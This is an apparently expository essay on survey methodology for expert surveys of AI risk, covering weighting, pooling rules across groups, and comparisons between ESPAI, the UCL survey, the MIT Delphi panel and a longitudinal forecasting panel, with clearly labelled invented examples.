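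Groups shrink quickly when an organiser corrects for several characteristics at once by dividing respondents into every combination. Raking avoids this problem because it needs only the population total for each characteristic, not for every combination. The organiser adjusts the weights to match the first total, then the second, and repeats until the weighted answers match both. If 1,000 people answer and the population is 25% industry and 40% based in Asia, the organiser adjusts the weights until those of industry respondents add up to 250 and those of respondents in Asia add up to 400.

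| Invented figures | Respondents | After adjusting sector | After adjusting region | After a second cycle | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, Asia | 30 | 50 | 64 | 67 | 2.23 |
| Industry, elsewhere | 120 | 200 | 175 | 183 | 1.52 |
| Universities, Asia | 300 | 265 | 336 | 333 | 1.11 |
| Universities, elsewhere | 550 | 485 | 425 | 417 | 0.76 |

Adjusting for region lowers industry's share from 25% to 23.9%, so the organiser has to repeat both adjustments. After the second cycle, both totals are correct to within a tenth of a point. The figures for combinations of the two may still be wrong, because the procedure doesn't check whether 67 is the true figure for industry researchers in Asia.

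Response-propensity weights use information about everyone invited, including those who didn't answer:

1. Record the same characteristics for every person on the list, such as employer, country and number of citations.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a model that estimates each person's probability of answering from those characteristics.
3. Give each respondent a weight of 1 divided by that probability.

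Kolenikov illustrates the method with an invented survey of university graduates. Men who took a bachelor's degree in 2007 had an estimated 35% chance of answering, so each one who answered stands for 2.9 invited people. Women who took a graduate degree in 2012 had a 70% chance, so each stands for 1.4. These weights make the weighted sample resemble the people invited, while post-stratification and raking make it resemble the population. Kolenikov recommends combining both kinds of adjustment where the data allow it.

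*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the Bao team that surveyed 2,352 AI scientists) applied such weights to a survey of scientists. The team invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate research ideas generated by AI models, and 6,749 took part. The weights barely changed the results, probably because they varied little. The team had already found no systematic difference between respondents and non-respondents on any characteristic it recorded. The exercise can't show whether scientists who dislike AI ignored the invitation.

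### When weights cannot help

All these methods assume that respondents think like the rest of their group. Suppose that in the industry example, concerned people in both sectors are twice as likely to answer as their colleagues. The true shares of concerned people are then 33% in industry and 25% at universities, or 27% overall. The weighted estimate of 42.5% is further from the truth than the unweighted 41.5%.

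Pollsters have often found that demographic weighting does little to reduce bias. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the bias. Pew Research Center cites two studies of volunteer online samples in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes increased it. More sophisticated methods don't make up for a poor choice of weighting characteristics. In Pew's test on three online surveys, each with more than 10,000 respondents, propensity weighting never performed better than raking.

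Weighting helps more when it uses a variable closely related to the opinion being measured, as when pollsters weight by party identification. Surveys of AI researchers could weight by whether someone has signed an open letter about AI safety, because matching signatures against the invitation list would show how many of those invited had signed. Weighting this way would not correct for differences among the many people who never sign anything.

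Researchers often lack reliable population figures to weight answers against. Pew Research Center (2025) left the answers of its 1,013 AI experts unweighted because no definitive benchmarks exist for this population, and warned that the results represent only those who responded. With enough information about everyone on its list of conference authors and presenters, Pew could have weighted the respondents to resemble that list, but not to resemble the whole field.

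An analyst can sometimes estimate the missing population totals. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) estimated the profile of Americans who use AI assistants, for whom no census exists, by multiplying census counts for each combination of age and education by estimated rates of AI use. Weighting the sample to match all adults would have been easier but wrong, because users are younger and better educated.

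For surveys of AI researchers, industry's share of the field is the figure organisers most need for weighting and one of the hardest to estimate. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey about researchers' immigration preferences, found that its respondents were more likely to be academics than a sample of 446 non-respondents, and calls this a common bias in surveys of AI talent. Counting the employers listed on published papers would miss engineers who don't publish. Organisers can at least try several values for industry's share. In the example, the estimate is 41.5% if industry makes up 15% of the field and 44% if it makes up 40%, so even a large error in the share would change the estimate only slightly.

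Region raises the same difficulty. In the UCL survey, 714 respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries. O'Donovan and colleagues report this as 17% of all respondents; it is 19% of those who named a country. China and India account for 60% of the 714, which leaves about 290 people in the other 45 countries. Without a census of AI researchers, we can't tell whether these countries are underrepresented relative to their share of the field. They are obviously underrepresented relative to their population, but that comparison is about who ought to have a say, not whether the sample reflects the field.

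### Choosing how much each group should count

Suppose a survey measures concern in three groups with no bias or sampling error. Academics make up 80% of the population, and 30% of them are concerned. Company researchers make up 15%, and 50% of them are concerned. Civil society staff make up the remaining 5%, and 70% of them are concerned. There are still many ways to combine these figures.

| Pooling rule (invented figures) | Academics | Companies | Civil society | Pooled result |
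|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to numbers | 80% | 15% | 5% | 35% |
| Equal voice for each group | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| By influence over AI development | 20% | 70% | 10% | 48% |

More data can't show which result is right, because each rule suits a different question. If organisers don't choose a rule, each group's weight depends on how many of its members were recruited. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares the public with "practitioners", a group of 76 that combines academics and industry professionals. It recruited through a university's email lists, social media and industry contacts, and received answers from 69 academics and 33 industry professionals before filtering. That ratio of about two to one reflects whom the team could reach. Sending every group the same number of invitations doesn't guarantee balance either. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities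 in AI reliability and security, spread its invitations roughly evenly across specialities, but the 53 responses were uneven.

Proportional pooling is the easiest rule to interpret. The 35% is the chance that a person picked at random from the whole population is concerned, and proportional pooling is the only rule that fits a claim beginning "X% of AI researchers think". But a group's size depends on hiring budgets and career paths, which are poor guides to how much its members know or have at stake. If all civil society staff went from unconcerned to concerned, the pooled figure would rise by only 5 points, however good their reasons.

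Equal voice prevents the largest group from dominating the result, and it suits a panel whose groups bring different kinds of knowledge. However, the result depends on how the organiser defines the groups. If the organiser split civil society into campaigners and think-tank staff, with 70% concerned in each, the pooled figure would rise from 50% to 55% even though nobody had changed their mind. Equal voice is also imprecise when the groups differ greatly in size. If 1,000 answers were divided among the groups in proportion to their share of the population, each civil society answer would count 16 times as much as an academic's, and the effective sample size would be about 320.

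Weighting by expertise is attractive for questions of fact, since people who understand how models work should be better at predicting how they might fail. But expertise is hard to measure. Nobody has shown that citations, seniority or any other credential identifies the people with the most accurate estimates of extinction risk. Self-ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge, yet surveys rely on them. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* excluded academics and industry professionals who rated their own AI knowledge below 3 out of 5, effectively giving them a weight of zero.

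A government that wants to predict what AI companies will do has good reason to give extra weight to the people who run them, because of their influence rather than their expertise. But if the survey is meant to summarise informed opinion, weighting by influence favours people who already have power and often a financial interest in the answer. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards assessments by people with political or financial stakes, and they object that a few technology leaders already dominate the debate.

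One paper on a survey of AI researchers favors hearing more from the public. In that survey, 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. People who may be harmed by a technology have a strong claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable, whether or not they can explain how it works. They may also notice failures that its developers miss. But being exposed to a risk doesn't make people good at estimating its probability, and averaging the public's forecasts with those of researchers would mix two kinds of information. Since AI could affect everyone, weighting groups by their size would also give researchers almost no influence on the result. It seems better to ask researchers what might happen, ask everyone what they would accept, and report the answers separately.

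### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey shows how much an unplanned pooling rule can matter. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then gave the probability that the long-run impact would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and the probability that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years after that.

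| Group | Invited | Answered | Extremely bad impact (mean) | Machines far better within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 18% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 24% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% | 50% |
| All groups pooled | 549 | 170 | 18% | 75% |

People at the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Members of the Greek association made up 46% of those invited and 15% of those who answered. The pooled figures therefore lean towards the views of the group most committed to the idea of general AI. The pooled 75% is higher than the median in three of the four groups.

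Weighting the groups equally would reduce the 18% estimate for an extremely bad impact to 14%, and weighting them by the number of people invited would reduce it to about 12%. Müller and Bostrom reported in their abstract that experts saw about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. The same two weightings would reduce that estimate to 28% and 25%, respectively.

Weighting by the number invited, which seems to be the standard correction for uneven response, would be unreliable here. Each Greek respondent would stand for almost ten people and each AGI respondent for about one and a half, so the 170 answers would give only as much precision as about 97 equally weighted ones. The calculation also assumes that the 26 Greek members who answered resemble the 224 who did not. Even if everyone had responded, the 549 people would be an odd population, made up of the attendees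 of a few conferences, one country's professional association and a list of highly cited authors, so the pooled figure has no correct value. Müller and Bostrom also published the results for each group, which are more informative. The two technically minded groups gave existential catastrophe less than half the probability that the two more theoretical groups did.

### When to report groups separately

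An organiser can test whether pooling matters by calculating the result under every defensible rule. If all the results support the same conclusion, publishing a single figure does little harm. In the invented example, the results range from 35% to 50%, so a headline that half of practitioners are concerned would depend entirely on the rule. In that case, the organiser should publish the separate figures of 30%, 50% and 70% side by side.

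Readers can apply their own weights if they also know how many people in each group were invited and how many answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) gives these numbers for a small expert panel. Both of the government experts invited answered, as did four of eight from industry, four of ten from non-profits and five of twelve academics. The groups are too small for their separate opinions to mean much, but readers can see how invitations and responses produced the panel's final mix.

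When a group is too small to report separately without exposing its members or presenting noise as a finding, the organiser can publish a pooled figure, state the pooling rule in the same sentence, and name the groups that were too small to show. Otherwise, readers will assume that each group in a panel "from academia, industry and government" contributed substantially to the result.

### The MIT Delphi panel of 272 experts

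The recent MIT-led Delphi study used a mixed panel. Members needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI lab, government agency or think tank, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 members, 269 met the first requirement and 228 met both. Saeri and colleagues call them AI risk specialists, so their answers shouldn't be treated as those of AI researchers in general.

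The team invited 826 people by email or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

Many members did not give full details about themselves.

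| Characteristic | Members in each category | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 102 university, 54 other research organisation, 30 other company, 20 other organisation, 12 government, 9 frontier AI company | 45 |
| Region | 91 North America, 76 Europe, 17 Asia, 15 Oceania, 6 Middle East, 3 Latin America and Caribbean, 2 Africa, 1 other | 61 |
| Gender | 184 male, 71 female, 14 other | 3 |

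The published percentages exclude panel members whose details are missing. For example, the 79% from Europe or North America is a share of the 211 people whose region is known. Among all 272 members, the figure could be between 61% and 84%. Frontier company staff could make up between 3% and 20% of the panel, and they may have had more reason than most to leave the question about their employer blank.

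Recruiting more African experts is the only real way to correct this imbalance. Weighting could not do so, because Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, and giving its two panel members that share of the total weight would cut the panel's effective size from 211 to about 50. It would also make two people's answers represent a whole continent.

Members rated 24 kinds of risk. For each one in which they claimed expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, members gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%)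 and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). When members assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

The panel judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to these risks, although neither group had its own seats on the panel. It considered governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible for addressing the risks.

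The panel's size also overstates how many people rated each risk. Between 34 and 163 of the 272 experts rated each one, and they had chosen to specialise in it. The trade publication IDM nevertheless reported that the 272 experts "judged 18 of these more than 10 per cent likely" to cause catastrophe. Specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own subject, and comparing two risks partly means comparing two sets of specialists. The question asking for members' top three concerns is more useful for ranking the risks, because every member could choose from the full list. In response, 26.8% of members included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation. Overreliance on AI came 8th by this measure but 20th by severity.

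In this Delphi study, members gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, after seeing the group's answers and anonymous reasons. This can correct misunderstandings and spread good arguments, but it can also draw people towards the majority, a pressure that anonymity reduces but doesn't remove. The final ratings are therefore not 272 independent opinions, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will probably be too narrow. Some members may also have kept their earlier answers for convenience, because the questionnaire filled them in automatically.

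Agreement can also grow because people leave the panel. Of the 272 members, 214 completed all three rounds. If half of the original panel rated a risk as severe, and 40 of the 58 who dropped out came from the other half, the share of remaining members who rated it severe would rise from 50% to 55% without anyone changing their mind. Comparing the first-round answers of the 58 with those of the 214 would show whether something like this happened. The team has made its data public, so anyone could check this if the files include the first round.

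## Comparing surveys that used different questions, samples or years

When two surveys of AI practitioners report different figures, the respondents may disagree, or the organisers may have measured similar opinions in different ways. A reader can compare six features of the surveys before attributing the gap to opinion:

1. Population: whom could the organisers have invited?
2. Date: when did people answer, as opposed to when the results came out?
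3. Wording: what event does the question describe, by what deadline, and what does it tell people to assume?
4. Answer format: did people type a number, tick a band, choose from a list or write in their own words?
5. Routing: who saw the question, and what had they just answered?
6. Statistic: is the published figure a median, a mean or a share of people?

For each difference between two surveys, the reader can ask which way it would push the result and whether it could explain the whole gap. If several features differ at once, their effects are hard to separate. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists five possible reasons for the gap between the Harvard audience poll and ESPAI, and nobody can say how much each contributed. In such cases, it is better to look for a more similar pair of questions in the two questionnaires.

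Readers can easily overlook which statistic a survey reports. Suppose organisers ask the members of a panel what share of the panel will say in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid, and the average answer is 20%. That figure is a forecast of how the panel will vote, not the probability that members assign to rapid progress. They could all be certain that progress will be slow and that a fifth of their colleagues will disagree.

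### ESPAI and the UCL survey side by side

| | ESPAI 2023, general extinction question | UCL survey, main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv from 2020 to early 2024 |
| Date | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Wording | Probability that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
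| Answer format | A number | Own words, which the team sorted into 51 categories |
| Routing | A random half of respondents, near the end | Everyone; 3,718 of 4,260 wrote something |
| Statistic | Median probability: 5% | Share of answers in the category: 3.4% |

All six features differ, and the last one alone rules out a direct comparison.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and is almost certain that fake videos will disrupt the next election in her country. She answers 10% in ESPAI. When the UCL team asks for the one thing that worries her most, she writes "misinformation", because it is close and likely. Her two answers are consistent, as Portfolio also points out in its report on ESPAI. Another researcher might put extinction at 1% and still name it as the biggest worry, because nothing else would be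 as bad.

The same reasoning applies to the whole field. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 47% of those who saw the general question gave a probability of at least 10%. If the two teams had surveyed the same people, both results could be right as long as about one in 14 of that 47% named existential risk as their main worry. It therefore doesn't follow from the UCL figure that few researchers take extinction seriously, or from the ESPAI figure that it is one of their leading worries. Karanam goes too far in suggesting that researchers are not concerned about existential risk, because the question ranked people's worries without measuring their strength.

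The 3.4% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL sorted the answers. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, the team refined the list, and each answer could go into up to three categories. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer went into about 1.4 categories, even though the question asked about "one thing".

Several categories lie close to existential risk:

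| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The sample answer for the disempowerment category describes humans losing power as AI systems grow more capable, which ESPAI's question would cover. Without overlap, the five categories together would account for 12% of answers, more than the largest single category, malicious use (10.6%). Some answers probably fell into more than one of the five, so the true total is probably a little lower. Depending on how the answers are grouped, one could therefore defend a figure anywhere between 3% and almost 12%.

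Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3% figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about controlling future AI. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often two coders agreed. Their broader finding, that no single worry dominates, would hold under any of these groupings.

Other questions in the two surveys are easier to compare. In 2023, ESPAI's organisers asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues report that 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario. The UCL team showed respondents a list of possible harms, and disinformation was among the three they chose most often.

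Respondents in ESPAI's 2024 round, like those in the UCL team's survey, ranked misinformation well above runaway AI. According to Portfolio, 83% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet in the same round, half of the answers to the extinction questions were 10% or higher. Much of the supposed conflict between the surveys comes from comparing a probability from one with a ranking from the other.

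### The two teams' criticisms of each other

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings. They object that the survey is run by an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking experts for probabilities leaves no room for other ways of seeing risk. The second objection is a fair criticism of the headline figure but not of the questionnaire, whose eleven scenarios included biased AI systems, inequality and authoritarian control. It also had a space for other concerns, which 115 people used. The organisation's focus is a good reason to read the questionnaire's wording closely, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

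Grace's October 2025 criticisms of the UCL survey, in AI Impacts' FAQ, are mostly about who answered it. She points to its lower response rate, the exclusion of a fifth of the completed questionnaires, an unclear method of choosing whom to invite, and the lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. The UCL team's March 2026 paper addresses some of these points by describing the arXiv list, the random selection and two reminders. But it doesn't compare respondents with non-respondents, and O'Donovan and colleagues say only that they assume some self-selection.

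Neither team's criticism explains the gap between the headline figures, because the surveys asked different questions. If the UCL team had sent its question to ESPAI's list and paid everyone $50, most people would probably still have named something other than extinction. ESPAI asked for probabilities and would have received them from the UCL team's list too.

### How far wording and format can move an answer

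In 2023, ESPAI's question about when machines will outperform humans at every task produced a date 17 years away when it used fixed probabilities and 34 years away when it used fixed years. Grace and colleagues also found later dates with fixed years in 2016 and 2022.

Two organisers who each used a different one of these formats could publish dates 17 years apart even if their respondents held the same opinions. That gap is larger than the 13-year change in ESPAI's combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The combined forecast is still comparable across rounds because the organisers used both formats each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years in the 2022 combined forecast.

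There is a bigger gap between the dates predicted for two events that sound almost the same. The first is when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is when they will be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The dates should be close, since occupations consist largely of tasks.

| ESPAI round | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
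|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, people gave automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may have made a distant date seem more natural.

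The choice of question can reverse a trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for full automation moved one year earlier when the question was about tasks and 28 years later when it was about occupations. Since 2022 both forecasts have moved earlier, so the direction of that change doesn't depend on which question is used.

Karger and colleagues (2023) found the most extreme wording effect when they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. One version of the question gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the usual version; a full six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Because the same version introduced both the examples and the "1 in X" format, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

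If AI researchers reacted in the same way, ESPAI's 5% would say very little about the size of the risk they have in mind. Grace doubts that they would, for several reasons:

- Someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave much more than 10%, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for minuscule chances.
- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and the lower answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones.
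- People who have thought a lot about the subject, and have probably come across other rare events along the way, give similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

The first reason is a good answer to the idea that people were rounding up, but it is weaker if people type "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The last reason is open to the objection that people who already feared AI were more likely to think about it. Her third point seems the strongest, because a list of lightning strikes can lower people's answers just as a blank box can raise them. The experiment makes the numbers look unstable, but it doesn't show that the lower number is people's true opinion. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect could exist among their respondents, though they think technical training may make it smaller.

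Small changes in definitions are easier to miss. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 authors from the two conferences ESPAI used at the time about the long-run effects of human-level AI. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, whereas ESPAI's was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so the three figures don't show that concern dipped and then recovered.

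Agree-or-disagree questions let respondents set their own threshold for agreeing. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, Michael and colleagues found that 36% thought it "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One linguist may call a 2% chance plausible while another requires 20%, so the 36% can't be matched to any point on ESPAI's scale.

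Forecasts also contain assumptions about what governments will do. A reader commenting on Hanania's article about expert disagreement suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect regulation to prevent disaster. These forecasters would raise their risk estimates if they lost faith in regulators, even if their view of the technology stayed the same.

### Did concern about extinction rise between 2023 and 2024?

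The median answer to ESPAI's general extinction question doubled from 5% in October 2023 to 10% in December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Most of the difference between these two changes arises because the answers were bunched together. In 2023, 47% of the answers were already at 10% or higher, so a rise of about three percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

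Across the three versions of the question, 46.5% of the 2,637 answers in 2023 were at least 10%, compared with 51% of the 1,489 answers in 2024. This rise of 4.5 points has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, assuming that the organisers divided people among the versions in the same proportions both times, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The evidence from the mean is weaker, because its rise of 2.1 points is almost exactly equal to the margin of error if half of the 2024 answers were to the general version and varied as much as in 2023.

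Changes in the list of people invited probably contributed little to the difference between the two rounds. The organisers used the same six venues both times and removed the people they had invited by mistake. Frontier companies have been publishing less at those venues, so their staff may make up a smaller share of the list. To use invented figures, if that share fell from 6% to 3% and their answers differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the result would move by only 0.6 points.

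The fall in the response rate between 2023 and 2024 is harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise. Suppose that opinion stayed the same, and that in 2023 people who would give 10% or more were as likely to answer as everyone else. If they were 1.2 times as likely to answer in 2024, that would produce the whole rise. Response rates differed by more than that between some demographic groups in 2023.

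The other questions offer a partial check, because having many more worried respondents should have raised concern about most risks. But the share who saw substantial or extreme cause for concern fell from 86% to 83% for false information and from 79% to 77% for the manipulation of public opinion. Concern about dangerous groups, authoritarian rulers and inequality was also flat or slightly lower. The share who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority rose slightly, from 70% to 72%. These figures suggest that the 2024 sample did not include many more people who were worried about AI in general, though it might have included many more who were worried about extinction in particular.

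A small real rise in concern about extinction seems the most likely explanation, but it would be wrong to call it a doubling or a trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who put the probability of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes at 10% or more fell by ten points, about twice as much as the later rise on the extinction questions.

The forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task show a clearer trend, because they have moved earlier in every round. But the size of the change depends on how it is described. Portfolio notes that the expected wait shrank by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight of those years had passed between the two forecasts, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier.

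These results describe opinion in December 2024. AI Impacts published them 21 months later, and a reader who treats them as current has to assume that AI progress since the survey changed few minds.

### Following the same people over time

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section. Its organisers draw up a new list for each round, although some authors take part in more than one round. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead follows the same experts and members of the public for three years.

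A panel measures change more precisely because each person serves as their own comparison. If n people answer in each of two rounds, and the answers have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the change in the mean is

cross-sections: s × √(2 / n)

panel: s × √(2(1 − r) / n)

where r is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. Suppose 300 people answer an extinction question in both rounds, with s at 23 points as in ESPAI and r at 0.8 (an invented but reasonable value). The margin of error on the change is 3.7 points for two separate samples and 1.6 points for a panel. Matching the panel would take 1,500 people in each cross-section.

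A panel also shows whose views changed. If a tenth of the field became much more worried and another tenth much less worried, ESPAI's averages could stay the same, but a panel would show both changes.

Surveying the same panel repeatedly has drawbacks. Committing to three years of questions takes more interest in forecasting than completing the 15-minute ESPAI survey, so the people who join may be less typical to begin with. Members also leave. If a panel lost 3% of its members each month, about a third would remain after three years, and a comparison of only their answers would describe an unusually patient group. The panel also leaves out researchers who enter the field after it starts, unless the organisers keep recruiting.

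Answering regularly may change people too. A panel member who repeatedly forecasts AI progress will probably read more about it. If concern rose in a panel, the organisers could check for this effect by asking a fresh sample the same questions.

The panel's main advantage over ESPAI is that many of its forecasts are specific enough to check. In one example from Portfolio, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. Question wording is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the public and the experts, because both groups answered the same questions, but the way each group was recruited could still affect it.

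Comparing the panel with ESPAI is riskier. In late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This overlaps with ESPAI's extinction question, but neither event includes the other:

| Outcome | Counts in the panel's question | Counts in ESPAI's question |
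|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-designed virus kills 15% of people, and society recovers | Yes | No |
| AI permanently takes control from humans but kills few of them | No | Yes |

Even if the same people answered both questions on the same day, they could give a higher probability to either one. If a chart continued ESPAI's line with the panel's figure, the change it showed might be due entirely to the wording.

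### What a report needs to disclose

Readers can make these comparisons only if the organisers publish enough detail. A usable report includes:

- the rule for whom to invite, the number invited, and any change in either since the last round;
- the dates on which people answered;
- the full questionnaire in its original order, with definitions, examples and anything people had to assume;
- the answer format for each question, including the limits of any bands;
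- who saw each question, whether the organisers chose them at random, and how many answered;
- the median with its interval, the quartiles, the mean, and the share above a threshold chosen in advance;
- for written answers, the list of categories, how many each answer could go into, and how often two coders agreed;
- the response rate with its formula, and the number of answers removed and why;
- for a panel, how members joined, how many answered in each round, and how those who left had answered at the start;
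- the anonymised answers, with small groups protected, so that others can recalculate the results to match another survey.
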